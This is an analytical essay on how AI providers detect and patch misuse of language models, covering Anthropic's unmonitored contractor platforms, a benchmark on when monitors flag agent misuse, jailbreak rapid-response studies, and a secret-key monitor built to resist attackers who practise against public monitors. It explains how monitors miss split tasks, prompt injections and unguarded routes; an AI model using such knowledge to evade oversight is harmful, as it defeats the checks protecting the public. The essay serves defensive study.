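In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that can recognise images whose fingerprints aren't on the list, which hash matching alone would have missed. But Anthropic counts the two kinds of find separately, so its figures contain no overlap, and the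 formula can't estimate a total because it would require dividing by zero.

### Planted tests and outside tips

A provider can also test its monitors by sending them requests they should flag. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about monitoring failures at Anthropic, recommends doing this regularly and treating the defence as compromised if a single planted request gets through. If a monitor flags 180 of 200 planted requests, its detection rate for that kind of request is about 90 percent. Even if it flags all 200, it could miss up to about 1.5 percent of such requests in the long run.

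Like other invented attacks, planted requests may not resemble real ones, so they are much better for checking whether a monitor is running at all than whether it would catch real misuse. To check that a monitor is running, a crude request is best, because if the monitor fails to flag it, something is obviously broken.

The same post suggests having an independent service log each request before it goes through, so that the provider can later check whether the records of inputs and outputs match. A provider could apply this idea to its classifiers. If a million requests went in and the classifier produced only 900,000 scores, 100,000 requests went unchecked. This comparison measures the classifier's coverage without relying on assumptions about what misuse looks like.

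Outside tips can expose misuse that every monitor missed, because the person reporting it may have noticed the harm rather than the text. In April 2026, Anthropic learned only through an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

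The number of tips is still a poor guide to the amount of misuse. A builder who pays a forged invoice has little reason to suspect that a language model helped write it, and is even less likely to know which company's model it was. When someone is preparing a weapon, there may be no victim to complain until it is too late.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Other people at those vendors, besides the contractors with the stolen key, could also use Anthropic's models without biological classifiers. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The gap covered all of the roughly 133 million exchanges on those platforms. It began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so the classifiers had never run there.

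The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the logging of flags as well as the blocking, so a chart of biology alerts from these platforms would have shown zero for eleven months, whether or not any of the 50,000 people had asked a dangerous question.

There were good reasons to monitor the contractors. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them, and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

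After discovering the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through the users' side of the stored conversations and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model's defences to test them. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

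The rescan is fairly good evidence that open requests for help with biological weapons were not common on the platforms. If Sonnet 5 would have caught half of any real cases, there could have been about six among the ordinary conversations, and if it would have caught only one in 20, there could have been 60. The rescan is much weaker evidence about users who disguised what they were doing. If Sonnet 5 was given only the users' messages, it may also have missed conversations in which the danger was clear only from the model's answers.

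The low number of flags is a little puzzling. Sonnet 5 flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, while the newest classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged about one in 2,000 exchanges of ordinary traffic. A transcript can contain several exchanges, but Anthropic says the conversations were mostly short, so this probably explains only part of the difference. Sonnet 5 may have raised far fewer false alarms. Or Anthropic may have asked it to flag only the most serious cases, in which case it probably missed some milder or better disguised ones.

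The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger problem. According to The Next Web, the Risk Report concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Yet Anthropic only sampled these transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378, finding nothing in them still allows for about 35 bad ones in the whole group. A reader might also fail to recognise a bad transcript, because the job involves asking for weapons instructions and a spy could type the same words as an honest tester.

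Anthropic also relies on its argument that a weapon-maker would need help over weeks, since most of these conversations were short. This argument is better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on Sonnet 5's detection rate. But the same person could have had many short conversations. thezvi also doubts that an attacker always needs weeks of help, since somebody stuck on one step might benefit a lot from a single answer.

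One crude test request sent through the human-feedback platforms would probably have exposed the fault on the first day. Anthropic's regular test prompts did not expose it because they did not go through those platforms. Its February risk report did not consider the platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

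Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and would guess that someone who claimed to have got around the classifiers might well have found a route where they weren't running, rather than a jailbreak that evaded them. An audit or a rescan can find misuse on such a route only if the provider thinks to check that route.

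## Whether detection comes before the harm is done

A monitor can flag misuse correctly but too late to prevent any harm. This depends on the timing of four events: the first sign of misuse in the traffic, the flag, the provider's action and the completion of the harm. The first three normally happen in that order, but the harm can be complete at any point in the sequence.

In the invoice example, the first sign might be the letter in the steel supplier's style on day 7, though this would be clear only in hindsight. A monitor with 30 days' history flags the account on day 10. If a reviewer needs two days to study the file, the provider can close the account on day 12, nine days before the thief asks for his friendly reminder. If the monitor had flagged only the reminder, on day 21, and the building firm had paid the next morning, the same review would have ended after the money had gone.

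Providers rarely publish all four dates. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Readers can't tell from the date of disruption alone how long the misuse had been going on or whether the harm was already complete.

### What a ban can still stop

An earlier ban does the most good when harm builds up day by day. The studio that ran thousands of invented characters on dating apps sent about 170,000 messages a day through Claude during the two weeks Anthropic examined. Each day of delay left more people paying to talk to characters they might have believed were human. A ban doesn't recover the money they have already spent, but it can prevent further charges unless the studio moves the characters to another company's model.

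Banning an account does not recover data that thieves have already copied. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Some of this harm is reversible because banks can replace cards, but a new national identity number is much harder to get.

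Sometimes nobody can undo the help a model has given. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledges that the ban stopped his design work but not the platform.

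A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. The value of a ban against this kind of misuse depends mainly on whether the user still needs help. This ban may still have been useful because, as far as Anthropic knows, the group did not yet have a working weapon when it lost this source of help.

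Even when an operation looks continuous, part of it can carry on after a ban. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and his software scheduled the videos on YouTube weeks or months ahead. Closing his accounts would stop him from writing new stories with Claude, but the videos already scheduled would still appear unless YouTube removed them.

### How much harm a delay allows

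If harm accumulates at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the share that the provider prevents:

share prevented = 1 − (detection delay + response delay) / length of the campaign

The detection delay runs from the start of the harm to the flag, and the response delay runs from the flag to the action that stops the harm. The length is how long the harm would have lasted without intervention. If the result is negative, the share prevented is zero.

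Suppose a fraud would run for 30 days, a monitor flags it after eight, and the provider stops it two days later. The total delay is ten days, so the provider prevents 1 − 10/30, or two thirds, of the harm.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a company at one in the morning and finishes by four. If the provider reviews its stored traffic every day at nine, it finds the intrusion five hours after it ended and prevents none of the harm, however quickly its staff then act. If three-hour intrusions begin at random times, a daily review would fall within one only about one time in eight. Even with an instant response, it would prevent an average of about 6 percent of the harm, assuming harm builds up at a steady rate during each intrusion.

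The table applies the formula to both cases and to a 34-hour theft. The 34 hours come from a real case in which intruders copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

| Total delay | 3-hour intrusion | 34-hour theft | 30-day fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90 minutes | 50% | 96% | Over 99% |
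| 1 day | 0% | 29% | 97% |
| 10 days | 0% | 0% | 67% |

A provider can't make up for slow detection by responding quickly. Anthropic shut out the contractors who had the stolen key within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

The length of the campaign is the weakest part of the formula, because nobody can observe how long a campaign would have lasted if the provider had not stopped it. If a fraud stopped on day 10 would have collapsed on day 12 anyway, the provider prevented a sixth of the harm rather than two thirds. Any claim about the share of harm prevented in a real case therefore requires guessing what the criminals would have done next.

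Harm is also often uneven over time. The invoice thief does all his financial damage in one payment, so a provider might prevent the whole loss by stopping him on day 12 but would prevent none of it an hour after the payment. A data thief may do most of the damage at the start by copying the most valuable database.

Influence operations often do little harm early on because they need time to find an audience. The French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified drew little visible engagement. The intervention therefore looks fairly early when judged by readership, even though it looks late when judged by the number of articles.

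### Timing the flag inside a conversation

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors flag an AI agent's misuse at the right moment. They define a "harm window", measured in messages, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's or attacker's overall goal.

In one transcript, a user gets an agent to steal from a fictional company through a series of smaller requests. At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to collect employees' passwords. The window for a timely first flag opens at message 25, when the agent announces that it will send the email. The agent later logs in as an employee, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends the company's financial information to the attacker. A first flag at message 14 counts as too early, because an unsent draft has harmed nobody, and one at message 71 counts as too late.

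The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated transcripts, including harmless tasks and refusals. Some of the attacks divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, as in the example, and others are prompt injections. The window's median length is ten messages for the divided tasks and only two for the injections, where the agent usually agrees to the planted instruction and immediately acts on it.

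Pramod and colleagues tried 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. The table shows results for four of these configurations on the divided tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The overall score (AUC) is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

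| What the monitor judges | Overall score | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Every message, with the conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

(The last two columns each use the threshold that gives the best result for that column, so they may describe different settings of the same monitor.)

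A monitor can have an excellent overall score but poor timing because the score uses only the highest suspicion rating in a transcript, wherever it occurs. Of the four monitors, the one that judged every message had the best overall score and the worst timing. It often reacted to the user's request just before the agent committed to doing anything harmful.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, so these results don't show that monitors catch divided tasks too late. A provider that blocked the agent at an early flag would prevent all of the harm. Pramod and colleagues penalise early flags because the provider would be interrupting an agent that hasn't yet done anything harmful. That is a reasonable objection to automatic blocking, but a weaker one to sending the conversation for review. They read 21 of the early flags and found that many pointed to preparatory steps, and only one followed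 a conversation that contained nothing harmful. When they counted flags up to four messages before the window as well timed, the results of the five monitors they compared rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

A better reason to worry about early flags is that a provider's reviewers might spend much of their time on attacks the model has already stopped. Pramod and colleagues edited harmful transcripts so that they ended with the model refusing at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these transcripts.

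On prompt injections, 95 percent of the first flags from the monitor that judged the agent's current action fell inside the window. The monitor that judged every message scored 0.52 overall, barely better than chance, because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored.

The 10 percent limit on false alarms is far too high for a provider with millions of conversations a day. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2 percent, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type tested with Gemma had no usable threshold. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because they chose thresholds on the same transcripts they used for testing. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's results on divided tasks by about 12 points on average.

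The transcripts have other limits. One Gemma model completed all of them and made up the tool results, so the attacks had no real effects. In the divided tasks, the model could see the attacker's final goal and sometimes acted on it before the user's requests called for it. Another AI model decided where the window opened in these tasks, and when a model from a different company checked 40 transcripts, the two models agreed on the message in 27. The attackers in the benchmark don't adapt to the monitor, as real ones would.

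For a provider, the biggest omission is probably elapsed time. The 44 messages in the example's window could take an agent a few minutes or a person a week. Even if offline monitoring correctly flags message 25 the next morning, the agent may have sent the stolen information hours earlier.

### Intrusions that take hours

Real intrusions can leave providers very little time. In one that Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic describes a trend of breaches completed in two to three hours, with single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel. These cases don't show how common such speeds are.

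Timing in the three-hour case also starts when the attackers use the token, so it excludes their preparation. The operator of one criminal pipeline downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. If an attacker uses a model to build such a pipeline, the provider may see the first sign long before the first break-in. It would be much better to flag the activity then, although many honest security researchers also search apps for exposed passwords.

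A short intrusion can also be part of a longer campaign. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques against each. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a provider that stopped the attacker after one day would have been too late for the first seven or eight companies but could have protected the rest. The steady-harm formula works reasonably well for the campaign as a whole, but is of very little use for estimating whether a particular company would have been protected.

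### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more dates than most accounts of misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations where appropriate. It made the case public on 13 November.

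The attack moved much faster than the investigation. In one example sequence, Claude took one to four hours to map a target, find a weakness and use it to get in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database, extract account details, create a hidden account for later access and sort the results. The ten-day investigation was long enough for many such sequences. But Anthropic banned accounts throughout, so ten days is the longest response delay for any account it found during the investigation.

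Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took or what share of the campaign it prevented. Anthropic does say that the attackers' claim to be doing defensive security tests let them avoid detection for long enough to launch their campaign, and that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. A monitor that relies on sustained activity is likely to detect an attack too late to protect the first victims, even if it protects later ones.

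Human review would have struggled to keep up in any case. In its shorter account, published under the same title, Anthropic first claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even at two requests per second, an agent would send 600 more while a reviewer spent five minutes on one alert. Claude's mistakes helped defenders somewhat, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and the attackers had to check its claims.

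Closing the accounts may not have ended the harm either. Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems for longer operations. Only the victim can remove a hidden account from its database, even after the provider has stopped the intruder from using its model.

### What late detection can still achieve

Late detection can still be useful. A provider that finds an attacker after the first theft can prevent the tenth by closing the attacker's accounts or, if the attacker is using a stolen key, by getting the key's owner to cancel it. If an attacker repeats one method against dozens of companies, this could prevent most of the harm.

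Warnings can also help people whose data has already been stolen. A company that learns of the theft can cancel its login tokens, change passwords and look for hidden accounts. One group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, who might not have known that they were victims. The LLM provider's records could help identify them, if it still had the relevant exchanges.

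But a warning can also come too late. The hacktivist who attacked European political organisations altered one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. A warning is much more useful to that victim before it restores the backups than afterwards.

The case for prosecution is more mixed. Stored prompts and tool calls can help investigators establish what an attacker did, and an arrest may prevent crimes that don't involve the original provider. Some attackers also make themselves easier to find, as one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did when he exposed his server's address and left a password in his software. But members of a state-sponsored group are much harder to arrest if they stay in the country that sponsors them. Anthropic shared information with authorities in both cases, which gives the authorities a chance to act but doesn't mean anyone will face trial.

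These benefits also don't reach every victim equally. The hacktivist also built a dark web service that let people search by name for individuals linked to a political movement. A warning lets those individuals prepare for harassment, but they can't change their political history the way they could change a password.

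## What a patch can repair after misuse is found

Once a provider has confirmed misuse, its responses can range from banning one account to withdrawing the model from everyone. A broader patch usually stops more misuse, but it also disrupts more legitimate users.

### From one account to every customer

The table lists six kinds of patch in order of reach. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from when the provider has the evidence in the second column.

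| Patch | Evidence needed | Speed | Cost to harmless users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Misuse traced to that account | Minutes to hours | Wrongly banned customers lose access | The same method from another account |
| Block a known pattern | One example of the jailbreak | Hours | Small, unless the pattern is common | Reworded versions |
| Retrain a classifier | One or more examples, plus harmless text | One to ten days | More false alarms on similar subjects | Methods unlike the examples |
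| Retrain the model | Many examples, plus tests of the model's other abilities | Days to weeks | Extra refusals, possibly worse answers | Methods unlike the examples |
| Restrict a feature | Signs that the misuse depends on that feature | Hours | Honest users lose the feature | Misuse through other features |
| Withdraw the model | A risk that no smaller patch can contain in time | Hours | Everyone loses the model | Misuse of other models |

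Banning a user doesn't stop his jailbreak from working for others. If a fraudster shares his jailbreak with a friend before losing his account, the friend can still use it, so the provider should usually patch the jailbreak as well as ban the user.

The simplest patch is a pattern rule. If every copy of a jailbreak opens with the same unusual paragraph, an engineer can block that paragraph the same day, and the rule works until someone rewrites the paragraph. A retrained classifier is more likely to recognise the rewritten version because it learns from many examples.

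Retraining the model may help when the classifier misses something, but it can also affect harmless requests. The provider has to check that a model that now refuses questions about nerve agents still helps with chemistry homework. Developers can also try to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning, but people can get around the current methods.

A provider can restrict a feature or withdraw the model without understanding the attack. For example, it can switch off a tool even if it has received only an alert about text in a customer's own cloud account.

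### One example of each jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that providers can repair a defence quickly. The researchers tested six published jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each guarded by a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model. From a few successful examples of each strategy, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers then used these imitations to improve the defence.

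Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods compared. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by an average of 99.6 percent. For unseen variants, such as the same trick with a different code, the reduction was 93.6 percent. If 500 attacks in 1,000 had worked before the patch, about two would still work after it, or 32 if the attacker used unseen variants.

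Pattern filters written by a language model also worked well against the strategies they were based on. With just one example, they cut the success rate more than fifteenfold. But they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did.

Much of the benefit came from the imitations. With one example per strategy and no imitations, the retrained classifier still let 12 percent of attacks succeed across seen strategies and variants combined. With the full set, this fell to about 1.3 percent. The imitations didn't have to be very good. For example, one asked for a household warning device when it should have asked for a bomb.

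All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied the harmless prompts for both training and testing. A provider whose customers write differently could see more false alarms.

The experiment also assumes that the provider has already solved the hardest problem, which is recognising a successful jailbreak once the response has gone out. The variants all belonged to the six strategies that the defence had already encountered, so the 93.6 percent doesn't apply to any other strategy. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired defence and design something to get past it.

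Peng and colleagues still make a good argument that providers might discover jailbreaks in time. Most people who find a jailbreak may be harmless, and many may use it only for something trivial, such as making the model swear. If the method spreads as a joke first, the provider can patch it before anyone tries it on a weapons question. This is probably true of jailbreaks that circulate on social media, but patching is much less likely to help against a careful criminal who finds his own method and tells nobody. Peng and colleagues also concede that rapid response may be inadequate by itself if a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage.

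### How much help fits between two patches

A provider that patches regularly can ask how much an attacker could gain before the next patch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is built around this kind of question. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people post online or that outside testers report for a reward. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if an amateur could afford them.

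The attacker in this case is a novice with less than $30,000 who needs more than two weeks to do large-scale harm. The safeguards protect people mainly by wasting his time. Let Q be the number of harmful requests he can usefully make per day, r the number he has made so far, and E(r) the extra time he has spent getting past the safeguards. Then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

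Suppose he needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards he would take 20 days. If getting past them takes another 50 days, he needs 70, and he never finishes if he would have given up after two months. The developer estimates how long such people persist and then calculates:

annual risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The risk that the model adds is the difference between this figure and the same calculation for a world without the model.

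The estimate of E(r) comes from paid testers, and patching complicates the test. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on every request could get all 60 answers in one afternoon, while a real novice would still be working on the first few when the patch arrived. The developer therefore patches during the test after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first, because experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. Each jailbreak then yields at most three answers, so getting all 60 would take at least 20 jailbreaks.

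Most of the argument for daily patching depends on that limit of three. The limit is reasonable for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on how today's experiment went. But a patient planner might use the first day to collect answers to every question they could foresee, and an agent copying databases can use hundreds of answers in an hour.

Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as another delay. A separate team of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time for each ban. If a new account takes one day and a ban comes after every 20 requests, bans delay the 60-request project by only two days. For someone buying access from a reseller, the delay could be a few minutes.

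Clymer and colleagues also simulate a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards and cannot be patched. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that allows itself one month to respond has time to restrict access. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary and the parameters are highly uncertain. For harms that take much less time to carry out, they think the developer probably couldn't update its defences in time, and they leave this problem open.

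### Fifty requests a day

Suppose an attacker sends 50 harmful requests a day, evenly spaced, and the monitor flags each with probability 0.2. The first flag comes, on average, on the fifth request, about two hours after the first. If that flag comes just after the daily patch, the attacker can send up to 50 more requests before the next patch. If the monitor also blocked the requests it flagged, it would stop about 10 of those 50 and let about 40 through.

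More generally, if p is the chance that the monitor flags a request and d is the number of days until the patch, the attacker can send about 1/p + 50 × d requests. The table gives this number for a daily patch and for one that takes ten days, the slower end of Anthropic's estimate for adjusting its classifiers.

| Chance of a flag | Requests before a daily patch | Requests before a ten-day patch |
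|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 505 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 550 |
| 0.002 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 0 | No patch | No patch |

When the monitor is reasonably good, patching faster helps far more than detecting better. Cutting the patch time from ten days to one prevents 450 requests, while raising the chance of a flag from 0.02 to 0.2 prevents only 45. Patching speed makes no difference if the monitor never flags the attack. The attacker has then sent 1,500 requests after a month, and the provider will fix the weakness only if it finds out about it another way.

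An average detection rate of 0.2 can hide jailbreaks that the monitor never recognises. If the monitor always recognised one jailbreak in five and never the other four, the provider would promptly patch that one and might think its system was working well.

### Repairs after break-ins in a game

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on repairs that people made under attack. It analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack against them and see whether it had worked.

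Most break-ins led to no repair because the owner had stopped playing. Owners returned within a week of only 27 percent of break-ins. When they did, they changed their defence within that week 78 percent of the time.

To find out whether the changes helped, the researchers looked at later attacks whose text closely resembled the one that had succeeded. Where such attacks occurred both before and after the repair, their success rate fell from 54 to 24 percent. Over the same periods, the success rate of similar attacks on other defenders barely changed, from 30 to 28 percent. The study's more careful estimate, based on the 203 break-ins with enough data, is that repair lowered the success rate by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders, with an uncertainty range of about 13 to 36 points.

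The effect depended on how similar later attacks were to the original. For the exact text that had worked before, success fell by 47.4 points relative to other defenders. With a looser definition of similarity, it fell by only 16.5 points. Across all recorded attempts, the exact text still worked 36 percent of the time after a change.

Providers should do better than this, since they can retrain classifiers and test them first, while the players mostly rewrote a few lines of instructions for 2023 models. The players also chose when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to come back, so the study can't prove that the repairs caused the whole fall. (Where owners changed nothing, similar attacks went on succeeding 55 percent of the time, which makes it less likely that the attacks simply wore out.)

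The records also helped attackers. When an attack had beaten a player, that player used the same text against somebody else within a week in 10 percent of cases, compared with 0.03 percent for similar attacks the player had never received. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a description of the technique, without the full text, would let people repair their defences while spreading fewer attacks. A provider that warns its customers about a new jailbreak also has to choose between sharing the full text and describing the technique, although its customers presumably have less reason to attack each other.

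### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic patch is to cut off all access to a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to a later company explanation quoted in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

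The suspension also affected people who didn't buy from Anthropic directly. Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests on to various models. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that nobody could use the model and that there was no known date for its return. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

As far as Anthropic could tell, the government banned Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Nobody had publicly shown that a criminal had misused the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which a security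 team would also ask.

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said the same standard would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. It later found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could spot the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same result.

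If those tests are right, the suspension did very little to keep this help from attackers, who could have got it from another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they would not have done much to reassure an official worried about what else the same bypass might unlock. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the worry.

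The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The standoff had lasted nearly three weeks, although *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) and other news reports put it at two. Mythos remained limited to a group of government-approved American organisations.

In the meantime, Anthropic had used smaller patches, including a stopgap that sent certain risky prompts to a less capable model (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*). The company then trained a new classifier, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing unit, evaluated both the old and new protections. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.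 Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

That 99 percent is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result on strategies their defence had already seen. It doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a variant. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one, and users had complained that Fable was too restrictive even before the suspension.

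The episode suggests that a provider can repair a weakness before anyone is known to have used it in a crime, if somebody reports it. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks for Fable, and a team will monitor the submission channels around the clock. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If developers and governments agreed on a scale, it might help them decide when a new classifier is enough and when to withdraw a model, but it wouldn't help with jailbreaks that nobody reports.

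### Models that nobody can withdraw

The government could remove Fable worldwide in an evening because every request went to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controlled. It could not have done this to a model whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Most of the six patches fail for a downloaded copy of a model. The developer has no account to ban when people run the model on their own computers. Users can delete a filter published alongside the model, and they can keep the old version if the developer retrains the model and releases a safer one. Taking down the download page stops some new users but doesn't affect existing copies.

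A company that hosts a released model for other people is in a better position because it can ban its own customers, add classifiers and stop offering the model, much as Anthropic can with Claude. But its customers can move to another host or, if they have the hardware, run the model themselves.

The remaining option is to make misuse less harmful. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that open models could offset their dangers by helping society defend itself, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In their formula, such measures would lower the damage per success or the chance of success, but wouldn't change the time needed to get past safeguards. They don't assess whether the benefits would be large enough to offset the dangers.

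Released weights also limit what a provider can achieve by patching its own model. If a downloaded model can do the same job, cutting off an attacker's access to Claude delays them only by the time it takes to switch.

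## Defences that must work before the first misuse is seen

An attacker who has practised on his own copy of a public monitor can send a harmful request that raises no flag, so the provider may have no example for building a patch. Aremu and colleagues designed their secret-key monitor for this situation. They followed the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. Providers can also restrict who may use a dangerous ability, or pay people to find weaknesses before criminals do.

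### A monitor with a secret key

An activation is like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The provider uses its key to choose a random, secret direction in that space. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples, so that the arrows point towards the secret direction when a response breaks the rules and away from it when the response is harmless. The training also penalises changes to the model's word predictions, so ordinary answers stay much the same.

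When the model answers a user, the provider measures how closely each activation *h* lines up with the secret direction *w*:

similarity = (h · w) / (|h| × |w|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The provider averages the results over the response, giving more weight to later tokens because harmful answers tend to become more explicit. If the average passes a threshold, the monitor flags the response. Like a probe, this check takes almost no compute.

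An attacker can know all of this and build his own version, but he has to guess the key. Two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so learning to avoid one barely helps him avoid the other. An ordinary probe lacks this protection because anyone who trains a probe on the same model will find roughly the same direction.

Aremu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. They compared the keyed monitor with two downloadable monitors and with a probe trained on the same examples but without a key. Uninformed attackers only tried to get harmful answers, while informed attackers also practised against a stand-in for the monitor. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

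| Monitor | Four uninformed attacks | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 64–90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 39–88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 33–86% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | 34–68% | 37% |

The 37 percent is an average over several wrong guesses of the key, and the results for individual guesses ranged from 24 to 59 percent. Practising against four wrong keys at once didn't help the attacker. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got past all four, and six of those 16 got past a fifth key the attacker hadn't seen.

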